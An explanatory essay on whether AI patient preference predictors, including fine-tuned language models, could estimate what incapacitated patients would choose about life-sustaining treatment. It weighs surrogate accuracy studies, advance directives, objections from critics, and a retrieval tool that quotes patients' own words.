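# Whether a machine can learn a person's values well enough to make life-and-death choices for them

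## How decisions are made now for patients who cannot decide

Many patients cannot take part in life-and-death decisions about their care because they are unconscious, sedated or delirious, or have advanced dementia. Doctors then ask someone else, usually a relative, what the patient would have wanted, but relatives often do not know. Ethicists and computer scientists have proposed that a computer program might help. It would learn something of the patient's values, from surveys of similar people or from the patient's own records, messages and conversations, and estimate what the patient would choose. In the boldest proposals, the program would make the decision itself. Any such program would supplement or replace an existing process that has its own rules and record of mistakes.

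Suppose a widower of 81 comes into hospital with severe pneumonia. He is unconscious, and a ventilator pushes air into his lungs through a tube in his windpipe. After ten days, the doctors think he may survive but will probably not walk or live alone again. He left no written instructions, and his son and daughter truthfully recall different things about him. His son wants the ventilator stopped because he remembers his father coming home from visits to a friend in a nursing home and saying he would rather be dead. His daughter wants treatment to continue because three years ago he chose a risky heart operation over a quiet decline so that he could see his grandchildren grow up.

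The father lacks *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision about his own treatment. Lacking capacity is common and sometimes temporary. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when key decisions had to be made, and reviews that put the share on psychiatric wards at around 40–45%.

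His doctors could *withhold* treatment, by not starting or stepping up something new, or *withdraw* it, by stopping something already under way, such as the ventilator. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ethical frameworks treat the two as morally equivalent. It describes a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 309 intensive care units across 21 European countries. Doctors withheld life-sustaining treatment from 15% of these patients and withdrew it from 12.2%. Within 30 days, 53.1% of the withholding group and 93.1% of the withdrawing group had died. Those patients were sicker and frailer to begin with, so the figures do not measure the effect of the decisions, but they do show how little chance there is to correct a wrong one. Doctors limited treatment more often in Northern Europe than in the South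 and East.

A *surrogate*, usually a relative, decides for a patient who lacks capacity. Patients can name one in advance. If they have not, the law in most US states ranks their relatives (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). This ranking doesn't help much in the father's case, because a son and a daughter normally have equal priority.

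Two rules guide surrogates' decisions. *Substituted judgment* requires them to choose what the patient would have chosen with capacity, which may differ from what they would want for themselves or for him. The *best-interests standard* requires them to choose what is best for the patient. Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order, in which the surrogate first follows any wishes the patient expressed beforehand. If there are none, the surrogate works out a presumed wish from the patient's values, past choices and remarks. If there is no evidence of these either, the surrogate uses best interests, understood as what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

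The father's case falls in the middle of that order. He gave no instruction, but he left remarks and choices, and each child relies on different ones. Moving to best interests would not solve the children's problem. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out that getting what one prefers counts as strong evidence of well-being, or even as part of it, so a surrogate under either rule has reason to ask what the patient wanted. The doctors might propose a time-limited trial, in which they continue the ventilator for an agreed period and then reassess. The children would learn more about their father's lungs, but the trial would not help them work out what he wanted.

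### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient cannot confirm whether a surrogate's answer is right, so researchers study patients who still have capacity. They describe an illness to the patient and ask whether he or she would want a given treatment, ask the surrogate separately to predict the reply, and count how often the two match.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment wishes with them.

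Relatives' 68% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. The figure is also an average, and it does not separate relatives who would stop treatment the patient wanted from those who would prolong treatment the patient would have refused. The studies judged relatives' answers against what patients said about an imagined illness on one occasion, and patients' wishes can change. The relatives were not making real decisions, either. A real decision might bring out knowledge that a questionnaire does not, or it might impair their judgment. Still, the law's usual reason for trusting relatives is that they know what the patient would want, and this figure is the best available measure of whether they do.

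An obvious remedy is for patients to write down their wishes or values and discuss them with their surrogates. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) tested this in a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses (62%) and children (29%). Every surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. Surrogates in the control group did so unaided. In the other four groups, surrogates first read a document the patient had completed, which either listed wishes for particular scenarios or stated general values. In two of these groups, one for each kind of document, the patient and surrogate also discussed it.

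None of the four versions significantly improved accuracy in any scenario or for any treatment. But when the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made the surrogate more comfortable and increased the sense that the surrogate understood the patient. So if a daughter is sure she knows what her father would want because they once talked about it, that talk may have increased her confidence more than her knowledge.

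The trial does not show why the documents failed to help. Perhaps they lacked the information needed to answer 36 separate questions, in which case neither a person nor a machine could have done much with them. Or perhaps the information was there, but relatives overlooked it because they already had a fixed picture of the patient. A machine might do better in the second case.

Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to having patients and surrogates talk in advance. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 426 pairs of dialysis patients and surrogates. In the intervention clinics, a trained nurse or social worker led each pair through a structured conversation about how they understood the illness, what they feared and what they wanted care to achieve. It typically took about an hour.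 Two weeks later, patient and surrogate separately answered questions about two situations, a severe complication with recovery unlikely and advanced dementia. They could choose life-sustaining treatment, comfort, or "not sure". In the intervention group 61.0% of pairs agreed, compared with 50.3% under usual care.

Those percentages cannot be compared with the 68%, because a pair had to match in both situations to count, and two answers of "not sure" counted as disagreement. Agreement after a joint session is also not quite the same as prediction, since the patient may also have moved towards the surrogate's view. But the result does suggest that a skilled conversation can achieve something that reading a form did not. Song and colleagues also combined agreement and confidence into one measure, to distinguish surrogates who knew the patient's wishes from those who only felt they did, and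 the intervention group scored better on it.

### Whose values the surrogate uses

Relatives who guess wrong may be answering for themselves, and survey experiments lend this some support. For *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) recruited an online sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each respondent read three stories about an unconscious 85-year-old and said whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. The stories differed in the patient's gender, whether the patient had dementia or was permanently bedridden or both, and whether the patient had asked for treatment in advance, asked for comfort, considered the question without deciding, or never considered it. When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose what they would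 want themselves. They were also more likely to override a request for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and more likely to choose life-extending treatment the patient didn't want if the patient did not have dementia.

A larger study with the same lead author appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 7 October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), nearly 6,000 people each considered one patient with dementia and one without. They endorsed life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of the others. Even when patients had a directive asking for such treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for those with dementia. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

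Not all of this is bias. Psychiatric News notes that the stories gave no odds of survival and did not state how severe the dementia was, so some respondents may have assumed that the patient with dementia had less to gain. That assumption is a weaker explanation for the finding on directives, because there the patient had said what they wanted, though a respondent could believe that the patient had signed without dementia in mind. The greater weakness is that the respondents were members of the public reading about strangers, whereas a son deciding for his father can draw on forty or fifty years of knowing him. The experiments make it likely that people fill gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences, but do not show how large those gaps are in a real family.

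### Why written instructions seldom settle the question

An *advance directive* is a document in which a person states treatment wishes, or names a surrogate, before losing the capacity to decide. *Advance care planning* is the wider process of talking through and recording one's wishes for future care. If the father had done either, his children might have had less to disagree about.

Many people do neither, although the rate varies considerably by country. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a completion rate of 11.1%, ranging from 7.7% among people with no formal education to 20.9% among those with at least a college education. The rate is higher in Germany, where more than a third of respondents to a representative survey had drafted a directive, according to *To bill or not to bill*, a study of German nursing homes.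 But the documents were six years old on average, most people had prepared them using only internet resources, and only about a quarter had asked a lawyer or doctor for help.

*Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial across 51 primary care practices with 64,915 older patients. In the practices that offered advance care planning sessions with a trained facilitator, only 4.6% of patients took part. The programme put more end-of-life wishes into medical records, but it also increased potentially burdensome care at the end of life in one subgroup of the patients who died. The researchers had hoped to reduce such care.

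Some of the reluctance may be deliberate. Of the patients interviewed for *Older patients and intensive care*, 35.7% had never thought about life-sustaining measures, and 73.1% would rather someone else decided, naming doctors and relatives equally often. These were the more able patients, since about half of those approached could not answer such questions at all. The survey may also help explain why short documents fail. Asked about five measures, 33.8% of patients accepted every one and 14.3% refused every one. About half wanted some but not others, so a form that offers only "everything" or "nothing" would misstate their wishes.

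Suppose the father had signed a common type of statement, refusing life support if there was "no reasonable hope of recovery". The doctors think he may live, but in a wheelchair and in a nursing home. The form does not settle whether that counts as recovery, so his children could still disagree. Funer and Hempeler describe directives as often vague or inapplicable to the decision at hand. Nicholas and colleagues add that wishes can change after signing and that patients often fail to explain the document to their surrogate or medical team.

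Even a clear, current directive can have little effect. Sviri and colleagues report a study of patients aged 80 or over in 24 Canadian intensive care units, where having a directive made little difference to how much life-sustaining treatment patients received or how long they took to die. In another study they cite, the orders in the medical record matched the patient's expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. Part of the problem is therefore that hospitals fail to record or act on wishes that are already known, which better knowledge of what patients want, from any source, would not fix.

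### What deciding does to relatives, and patients who have none

*Systematic Review: The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011), the main review of how these decisions affect surrogates, covered 40 studies. According to Relias Media's summary, *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from having made the decision, most often through stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen rightly. Sviri and colleagues add that these effects typically lasted months and sometimes years, and that symptoms pointing to a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder were especially common among relatives who had shared in end-of-life decisions. Observational studies like these cannot fully separate the strain of deciding from the strain of losing the person.

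Nine of the 40 studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped. The most common source of relief from the burden was knowing which choice fitted the patient's preferences. Better information about patients could therefore help surrogates as well as improve accuracy, which suggests testing whether a tool eases the burden on those who use it. Preparation may also help. In the dialysis trial, bereaved surrogates in the intervention group had less anxiety than those in the control group, though their depression and post-traumatic distress were similar.

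Some patients lack capacity and have no recognised surrogate. The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) calls them *unrepresented*. If the father had no children, and no friend whom the hospital could trace, no one could report the remark about the nursing home or the reasons for the heart operation. Depending on local law, doctors, an ethics committee or a guardian would have to decide, and they would probably rely on his best interests because they had nothing else to go on.

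### Three jobs a machine might do

Most current proposals rely on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can also take in a person's letters, messages or medical notes and answer questions about them.

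Such a machine could do three different things for the father, and people who argue about the idea do not always have the same one in mind.

A machine could help with *elicitation*, which means finding out what a person values by asking questions or posing choices. This has to happen while the patient still has capacity. A year before the pneumonia, a chatbot might have asked him whether the dependence, the confusion, or the lack of visitors had upset him about his friend's life in the nursing home. He could have read the resulting record and corrected it. His children would then have his own words, but they would still have to apply them to the decision about the ventilator.

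A program could predict his choice after he has lost capacity, when he can no longer correct its mistakes. It might base its prediction on what similar people say they would want (a *population predictor*) or on his own emails and records (a *personalised predictor*), and give, say, a 70% chance that he would refuse further treatment. Researchers can score these predictions as they have scored those of relatives, so the program would have to be right more than 68% of the time to do better. The son and daughter would still decide, using the prediction as additional evidence.

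Or the machine could make the choice itself, without a surrogate. Funer and Hempeler mention one proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. Accuracy alone would not justify that. Someone would also have to decide how high the machine's confidence must be before doctors stop a ventilator, who may overrule it, and who is responsible for a mistake.

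In a hospital, it may be hard to keep predicting a patient's choice separate from making it. If two exhausted people cannot agree and the doctors use a machine's numerical prediction to break the tie, the machine has in effect decided, whatever is written on the consent form. Eliciting a person's values is more clearly distinct from predicting their choices, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A chatbot that was good at getting the father to talk about his friend might be poor at predicting, from what he said, whether he would accept ten days on a ventilator.

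## The case for predicting what the person would choose

Advocates of prediction argue that relatives so often misjudge what a patient would want that doctors and families should look for other evidence. The first proposals were to infer the patient's wishes from the choices of similar people.

### Predicting from similar people

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a predictor that reduced surveys of US adults to one rule: a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise refuses it. The rule took no account of who the patient was, yet it matched patients' stated wishes about as often as their surrogates did. It would predict that the father wants the ventilator continued, provided the doctors expect his mind to recover, but it would predict the same for a man who dreaded nursing homes above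 everything else.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler wanted predictions that varied with the person, and in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014) they described how to build a population predictor. The first step would be to survey a representative sample of adults. Most of the 110 to 130 questions would be about the respondents themselves, including their age, education, religion, health, mood, attitudes to death and experience of hospitals. A few would be about general goals, such as whether respondents would accept a shorter life to preserve its quality.

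The remaining questions would describe 10 to 20 imagined situations in which respondents could not make their own decisions. Each description would include how impaired the respondent's thinking was before treatment, how burdensome and risky the treatment would be, what condition might follow, how likely that was and how long it would last. A situation close to the father's might involve several more weeks of intensive care, a good chance of living for a year or more with a clear mind but needing daily help, and a smaller chance of dying anyway. Respondents would say how much they wanted the treatment, knowing that the alternative was comfort care and death, and how strongly they felt. There are millions of possible combinations, so the survey would concentrate on the most common and most difficult ones.

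Statisticians would then work out how the answers varied with the respondents' characteristics. Rid and Wendler give the example of a college-educated woman of 57 who is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. A doctor would enter her details and prognosis, and the model would return the probability that she would want treatment. For the father, the doctor would enter his age, his education and the fact that he was a widower. His visits to the nursing home might count too, because the survey covers contact with people who have lost capacity, but the model would not take into account what he said when he came home.

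Rid and Wendler expected this model to beat relatives. The average person's preference already predicted patients' answers as well as relatives did, so they reasoned that adding characteristics known to correlate with treatment wishes should make the predictions more accurate. They also cited research from many fields in which statistical formulas equalled expert judgement in 40% of comparisons and outdid it in the other 60%. But in one study they cite, adding age, education and other characteristics didn't improve the predictions at all. They attributed this to the sample, in which everyone was over 65, about 90% were white and about 70% were Protestant. They may be right, but the expected gain from personal characteristics was still a hypothesis.

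Some of the inputs would also have to come from relatives. Rid and Wendler note that a surrogate asked how religious the patient was may describe their own faith instead. This would carry the surrogate's bias into the prediction, a problem that does not arise with age and sex.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* (Lamanna and Byrne, 2018) proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would make more individual predictions. It would learn from the health records of patients who had faced a similar decision while they could still speak for themselves. For a patient left unable to speak by brain cancer, for example, it would use the records of people who had accepted or refused similarly risky surgery. It would compare their histories, earlier choices and recorded wishes with the patient's, and estimate the probability that the patient would consent. Social media could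 add clues, such as a "like" for an organisation that campaigns for assisted dying.

The algorithm would therefore learn from real decisions, whereas Rid and Wendler's survey relies on imagined ones. But doctors influence real decisions. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study of prostate cancer in which the best predictor of a man's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he saw. Surgeons' patients tended to choose surgery, and radiotherapists' patients tended to choose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on such records could end up predicting what doctors recommend rather than what patients prefer.

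### Predicting from the person's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting a large language model to one patient and calls the result a P4. Rid and Wendler are co-authors, and the article presents the P4 as compatible with their earlier predictor.

Its opening case is a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who, six months later, is in a persistent vegetative state and fed by tube. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse it, while a personalised predictor, based on her own writing, might give a high chance that she would accept it.

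The article lists five kinds of data that such a predictor could use, alone or together.

| Data | Where it would come from | What it might add about the father |
|---|---|---|
| The person's writing and past choices | Emails, posts, health records, transcribed talks with doctors | An email about his friend, or a note of why he chose the heart operation |
| Answers to direct questions | Questionnaires or interviews while the person has capacity | His opinion of life in a wheelchair |
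| Choices between trade-offs | Repeated choices in a waiting room or an app, perhaps as a game | How much independence he would give up for another year |
| Other people's accounts | Questions to relatives and friends, usually after the person loses capacity | The conflicting memories of his son and daughter |
| Population data | A base model trained on many people's surveys or records | What similar widowers want, where his own records are silent |

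Earp and colleagues would use this material to *fine-tune* a language model. A language model's output depends on billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection of text and adjusts some of those numbers. The model keeps its general command of language, but its answers shift towards the new material. Developers can give some texts more weight by repeating them more often during fine-tuning, so a medical questionnaire could count for more than a shopping history.

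The other main method leaves the model as it is and puts the material in the *prompt*, the text a user submits with a question. A nurse could paste in an interview with the father and ask whether he would want the ventilator continued. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* favours fine-tuning because it can use far more text, but accepts that a working system may need both. The paper also presumes that a fine-tuned model could infer preferences the person never stated. But prompting has a practical advantage at the bedside, because the son and daughter could read the interview themselves, remove a sentence they thought misleading, and see whether the prediction changed. They couldn't easily do that with a fine-tuned model, because training spreads the effect of each sentence over a great many settings.

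Doctors or relatives would ask the predictor which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want the decision made (for instance, how much say the family should have), and how certain and strong those preferences were. The father, for example, might have mildly preferred to stop treatment but felt strongly that his children should agree, which a prediction about the ventilator alone would not show.

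Earp and colleagues call the adapted model a "digital psychological twin", after the computer models of a patient's body that engineers call digital twins. They mean that people could put new questions to the model and get answers that reflect the patient's values, not that the model is conscious or holds a copy of the patient's mind. The article's evidence that such a twin is possible was indirect. A model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions, and other models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers. Earp and colleagues concede that going from film ratings to life-or-death decisions is "no small leap".

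Earp and colleagues also claim that a personalised predictor, given enough personal data, would work even for someone quite unlike other people of the same background, which seems too strong. The underlying model has learned from the writing of millions of strangers, and if the father wrote nothing about dependence in his emails, the model may use their views instead. Starke and Jox, two early critics, warned that it could fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers fine-tune the model and that only tests can settle the question. Starke and Jox have since helped to build a preference predictor of their own, using other machine-learning methods.

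### The argument in four steps

The advocates' case can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a patient lacks capacity, care should follow what the patient would have chosen.
2. Surrogates often get that choice wrong.
3. A machine could get it wrong less often.
4. Doctors and surrogates should therefore at least hear the machine's prediction before they decide.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that the target is the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would have said, so the word "chosen" in the opening premise needs some care. If a woman refused drips only because she was terrified of needles, they would not withhold a drip from her once she was unconscious. Most people would probably agree. But this target makes success harder to measure,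 because researchers can check a prediction against what people say they would choose but can't check it directly against their deeper values.

The advocates have a good case that surrogates are unreliable, but they overstate it. The 2024 article puts relatives' accuracy at around chance, but the review it cites found 68%, so a machine that did slightly better than chance would be worse than the average relative.

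The claim that a machine could do better rests on early results. Earp and colleagues point to Starke's prototype, which reached up to 70.6%, and to a study in which researchers gave language models long interviews with 1,052 people and had them answer survey questions as those people would. The 85% they cite for that study compares how often the models matched people's answers with how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later, though Earp and colleagues at one point treat it as accuracy. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time, the models' accuracy would be 68%, no better than that of relatives on treatment questions.

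The case for prediction could hold even if the machine were only as accurate as relatives, provided it made different mistakes. Suppose a son and daughter tend to overestimate how much their father would endure, while the machine errs mainly on questions he never wrote about. The children and the machine together could be right more often than either alone. A note in the 2024 article suggests comparing surrogates who decide as they do now with surrogates who also have a prediction, which would test this.

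People who reject the conclusion disagree with different parts of the argument. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Some people reject the moral claim, perhaps because they think the family has a say of its own or that doctors should simply do what is best for the patient. Philosophers who object on grounds of autonomy accept that the patient's values matter but deny that a correct prediction is enough to respect them.

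Hardly anyone claims that relatives accurately predict what patients would choose. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, agrees that care should normally reflect patients' preferences and that surrogates are unreliable, but doubts that a language model can do better. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, estimates that people's own preferences about future treatment are 60–80% reliable, and argues that no one could validate a predictor beyond that limit. On this view, some of relatives' apparent mistakes occur because patients give different answers at different times, and a machine would have the same problem.

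Others accept that relatives are often wrong but want a different remedy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) proposes another AI tool, and supporters of advance care planning would rather ask people while they can still answer. Advocates of prediction reply that most people still have no usable directive after decades of encouragement, and that a predictor could draft one for people to correct while they are still well.

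### Replies to three technical objections

Sharadin objects that changes to a prompt that should make no difference, such as a politer tone or a different choice of words, can alter a language model's answer. If "Would he want to stay on the ventilator?" and "Would he accept continued life support?" produced different predictions, the family would not know which to believe. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can reduce the problem by asking the same question in many wordings and combining the results, and by training the staff who use the system. They add that people have the same weakness, since the way a doctor describes a treatment affects whether patients accept it.

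This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but weaker evidence that the predictions would be right, because a model could give the same wrong answer to every wording. Earp and colleagues accept that stable predictions would still need validating, and point out that so do relatives' predictions, since no one can ask the patient.

Starke and Jox, among others, object that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons behind the patient's preferences. They argue that this understanding comes from shared experience and that a language model lacks it. Earp and colleagues reply that it depends on what "understanding" means. Language models probably don't have a conscious sense of things falling into place, but perhaps they understand in some weaker senses. Earp and colleagues doubt that either kind is necessary. It helps a family to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment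 if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, even if no one knows why.

They also see a double standard. Suppose a daughter correctly reports what her father told her last month but doesn't know his reasons. Few people would say that following her report failed to respect him, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine know his reasons.

That comparison works best when the patient has said something that can be reported. Our widower never said what he would want in his present condition. To infer from his heart operation whether he would want the ventilator, someone has to judge why he accepted the earlier risk. He might accept a nursing home where his grandchildren could visit if he did it to see them grow up, but he might not if he did it to stay independent. A patient's reasons matter most when he has left no clear statement, which is also when his family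 would most want a prediction.

Earp and colleagues suggest, as a partial answer, that a predictor could point to evidence for people to assess. They imagine one that cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. The email may not be what produced the prediction, because a language model can generate a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. But relatives can check that the email exists and decide how much it matters, so finding it can help them even if the machine didn't understand it.

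Rzepiński and two colleagues want to be certain that a decision matches the patient's preferences, and object that inference from patterns in data can never guarantee this. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate could meet that standard, and perhaps the patient couldn't either. Doctors routinely use treatments without fully knowing how they work, provided there is good evidence that the treatments work. The reply succeeds because a demand for certainty would also rule out the children's judgment. But it doesn't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable when the decision may result in a death.

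The 2024 article warns that language models can write confidently whether or not they are right, and suggests that a predictor should calculate and state its own uncertainty. If the predictor accurately reported that it was only 55% sure of the father's choice, his children would know that it had little to add. They might not gather that from a fluent paragraph about his love of independence.

### Why the comparison is with surrogates

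Advocates base much of their case on comparing the machine with the people who would otherwise decide. The father's doctors cannot wait until someone knows the answer, because leaving the ventilator on is also a decision. If no method is perfect, the sensible test is whether a prediction would lead to a better outcome than deciding without one.

Critics accept the comparison with relatives but dispute how much more accurate the machine must be. Some say a small advantage would not justify the cost, the loss of privacy and the work of running the system. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues concede that their case is strongest if the gain in accuracy is large, but think that even a predictor only as accurate as relatives could be faster, draw on more recent information and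 relieve some of their strain. Rid and Wendler are more cautious about relieving strain. They warn that surrogates who see a probability also learn how likely the prediction is to be wrong, which could make a confident daughter less sure and more distressed.

Unrepresented patients have no relative whose accuracy a prediction would need to beat. A prediction as accurate as a typical relative's would give doctors evidence of these patients' wishes where they now have none. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* says prediction will probably help most in these cases.

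A personalised predictor would be hardest to use safely for a patient with no relative available to unlock their email, consent to a search of it or notice that the model had misread a joke. The article lists several ways to proceed without the patient's prior consent, including using only public information, without recommending one over the others. A population predictor needs much less information, and hospital records would normally give the patient's age and sex, but it would reveal far less about the person.

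### Advice, with the decision left to people

Shalowitz and colleagues described three ways to use a prediction. It could inform the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or be an option that patients choose in advance. Later proposals mostly use it to inform the surrogate. Rid and Wendler would let surrogates override the prediction, and would have an independent non-profit body run the system so that hospitals could not adjust it to save money or free a bed. Lamanna and Byrne call algorithms "decision aids, not dictates". Earp and colleagues want the personalised predictor to be used at first only to support human decisions, with consent from the patient or a surrogate for each type of data. They note, however, that Hubbard and Greenblum would let a more accurate and less biased machine replace the family.

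The predictor's advice could be useful even when relatives reject it. If it gave a high probability that the father would refuse further treatment, a daughter who disagreed would have to explain why. She might bring up a conversation that was never written down, which would be a good reason to discount the prediction. She might also realise that she was describing what she could bear rather than what he would choose.

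Relatives seem open to using a predictor if they keep control of the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had experience as surrogates, 21 of whom supported using one. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A common theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. If predictions are only advisory, relatives who hold this view could disregard even a correct one.

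## The case for finding and recording the person's own words

Relatives who want to keep control of the decision may find something the patient wrote more useful than an estimate of what he would choose. Several critics of prediction would therefore use machines to find what a person has already said, or to help people state their wishes while they still can, and would leave the conclusions to people.

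### A dilemma for personalised predictors

Beatrice Marchegiani of the University of Oxford makes the fullest argument for this view in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. She argues that a personalised predictor's output should match what the patient would have chosen and rest on evidence about that individual, since otherwise it is no better than a population predictor. She counts evidence as individual only if it directly reflects beliefs or commitments the person expressed, so an email in which the father called dependence unbearable would count, but his age would not.

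She then argues that a predictor fails whether or not the patient's data contain relevant statements. If they do, the predictor may get the answer right, but only because of those statements, which doctors and relatives could read for themselves. If they don't, the predictor still produces an answer by filling the gap with patterns from its general training data, so even a correct answer would come from what other people tend to want.

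Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed, and she left no directive. In one version, Alice had a long talk with a close friend a month before the crash about a right-to-die case in the news, and wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the conversation itself, because they could see that it was recent, serious and with someone she trusted.

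In another version, Alice never wrote about illness, religion or death. The predictor's output is that she wants to stay on life support, stated with equal confidence. In the version that Marchegiani considers most realistic, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she repeated that view in many messages. Lately she had told a friend that she doubted it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she stated most often.

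Marchegiani sees little use in repeating important texts during training, since anyone who already knows which texts are important can read them. Favouring recent or private messages would not help either, because Alice's messages to her friend and to her family are all recent and private.

Some of this criticism applies only to predictors fine-tuned on the text of messages alone. Marchegiani says fine-tuning strips out the date of a message, who received it and whether it was a joke. Developers could add the date and recipient to the training text, or put the messages into the prompt with those details attached, although tone would still be hard to recover. She objects that years of messages would not fit into a prompt, but a program could search the messages first and include only the relevant ones.

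Her point about tracing is harder to answer. Once a model has been fine-tuned, no one can reliably tell whether a particular answer came from the patient's messages or from the general training data. Alice's family would see a confident sentence either way, without knowing whether she had ever discussed the subject. Starke and Jox point out in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that a model that falls back on common opinion might express it in the patient's favourite phrases. A population predictor is less likely to mislead people in this way because they know its answer is a statistic.

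### Text, choices and groups

Sharadin questions whether a model's ability to produce text shows that it can predict choices. Earp and colleagues had argued that language models are built to predict, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences too. Sharadin replies that climate models are also built to predict, and no amount of data would make them good at predicting medical preferences. If a language model writes emails that sound like the father's, that is evidence that it has learned how he writes.

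The comparison with climate models goes too far, because people's writing, unlike weather data, contains many of their choices and reasons. A model that can continue the father's emails may have learned something about what he cares about. But Sharadin is right that a model can imitate someone well without predicting their choices well, so developers would have to test the predictions directly.

Mertes (2024), in *The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, objects that AI can only draw probabilistic conclusions about groups, and that it is misleading to present them as conclusions about an individual. If a predictor gives a 70% chance that the father would refuse the ventilator, the figure means that about 70% of people with data like his would refuse, but it does not show whether he is one of them.

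This is a good reason to word the output carefully, but it applies to people as well as machines. The father's doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients when they estimate his chance of walking again. His son similarly relies on what people usually mean by "I'd rather be dead" when he takes those words seriously. The narrower the group, the more the figure depends on what this man said and did.

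### Searching for what the person said

Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would find passages the patient wrote and show them unchanged. It relies on *vector search*, which finds text by its meaning. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Someone with permission collects the patient's emails, messages, posts and records. A program divides them into short passages and keeps the date, the source and a link to the original.
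2. A second program turns each passage into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "losing independence" could find a complaint about being washed by a nurse, even though the two have no words in common.
3. A doctor enters the decision, and a language model rewrites it as two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage".
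4. The program converts both statements into vectors and picks out the passages closest to each.
5. A language model arranges these passages in two lists, for and against treatment, with every quotation word for word and linked to its source.
6. The relatives and doctors read the lists, open the original conversations if they wish, and decide.

In the sample result for Alice, the list against treatment includes a 2021 email to her sister about not wanting to live attached to machines. The list for treatment includes a message to her partner, sent during an illness scare, about not wanting to leave her children alone. Her family might conclude that the message to her partner was about dying young and give it less weight now that she would be severely disabled, a judgement they could not make if they were given only a prediction.

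If Alice had written nothing relevant, the retriever might return no passages or a few that were obviously beside the point. Her family would then know that her messages could not help them.

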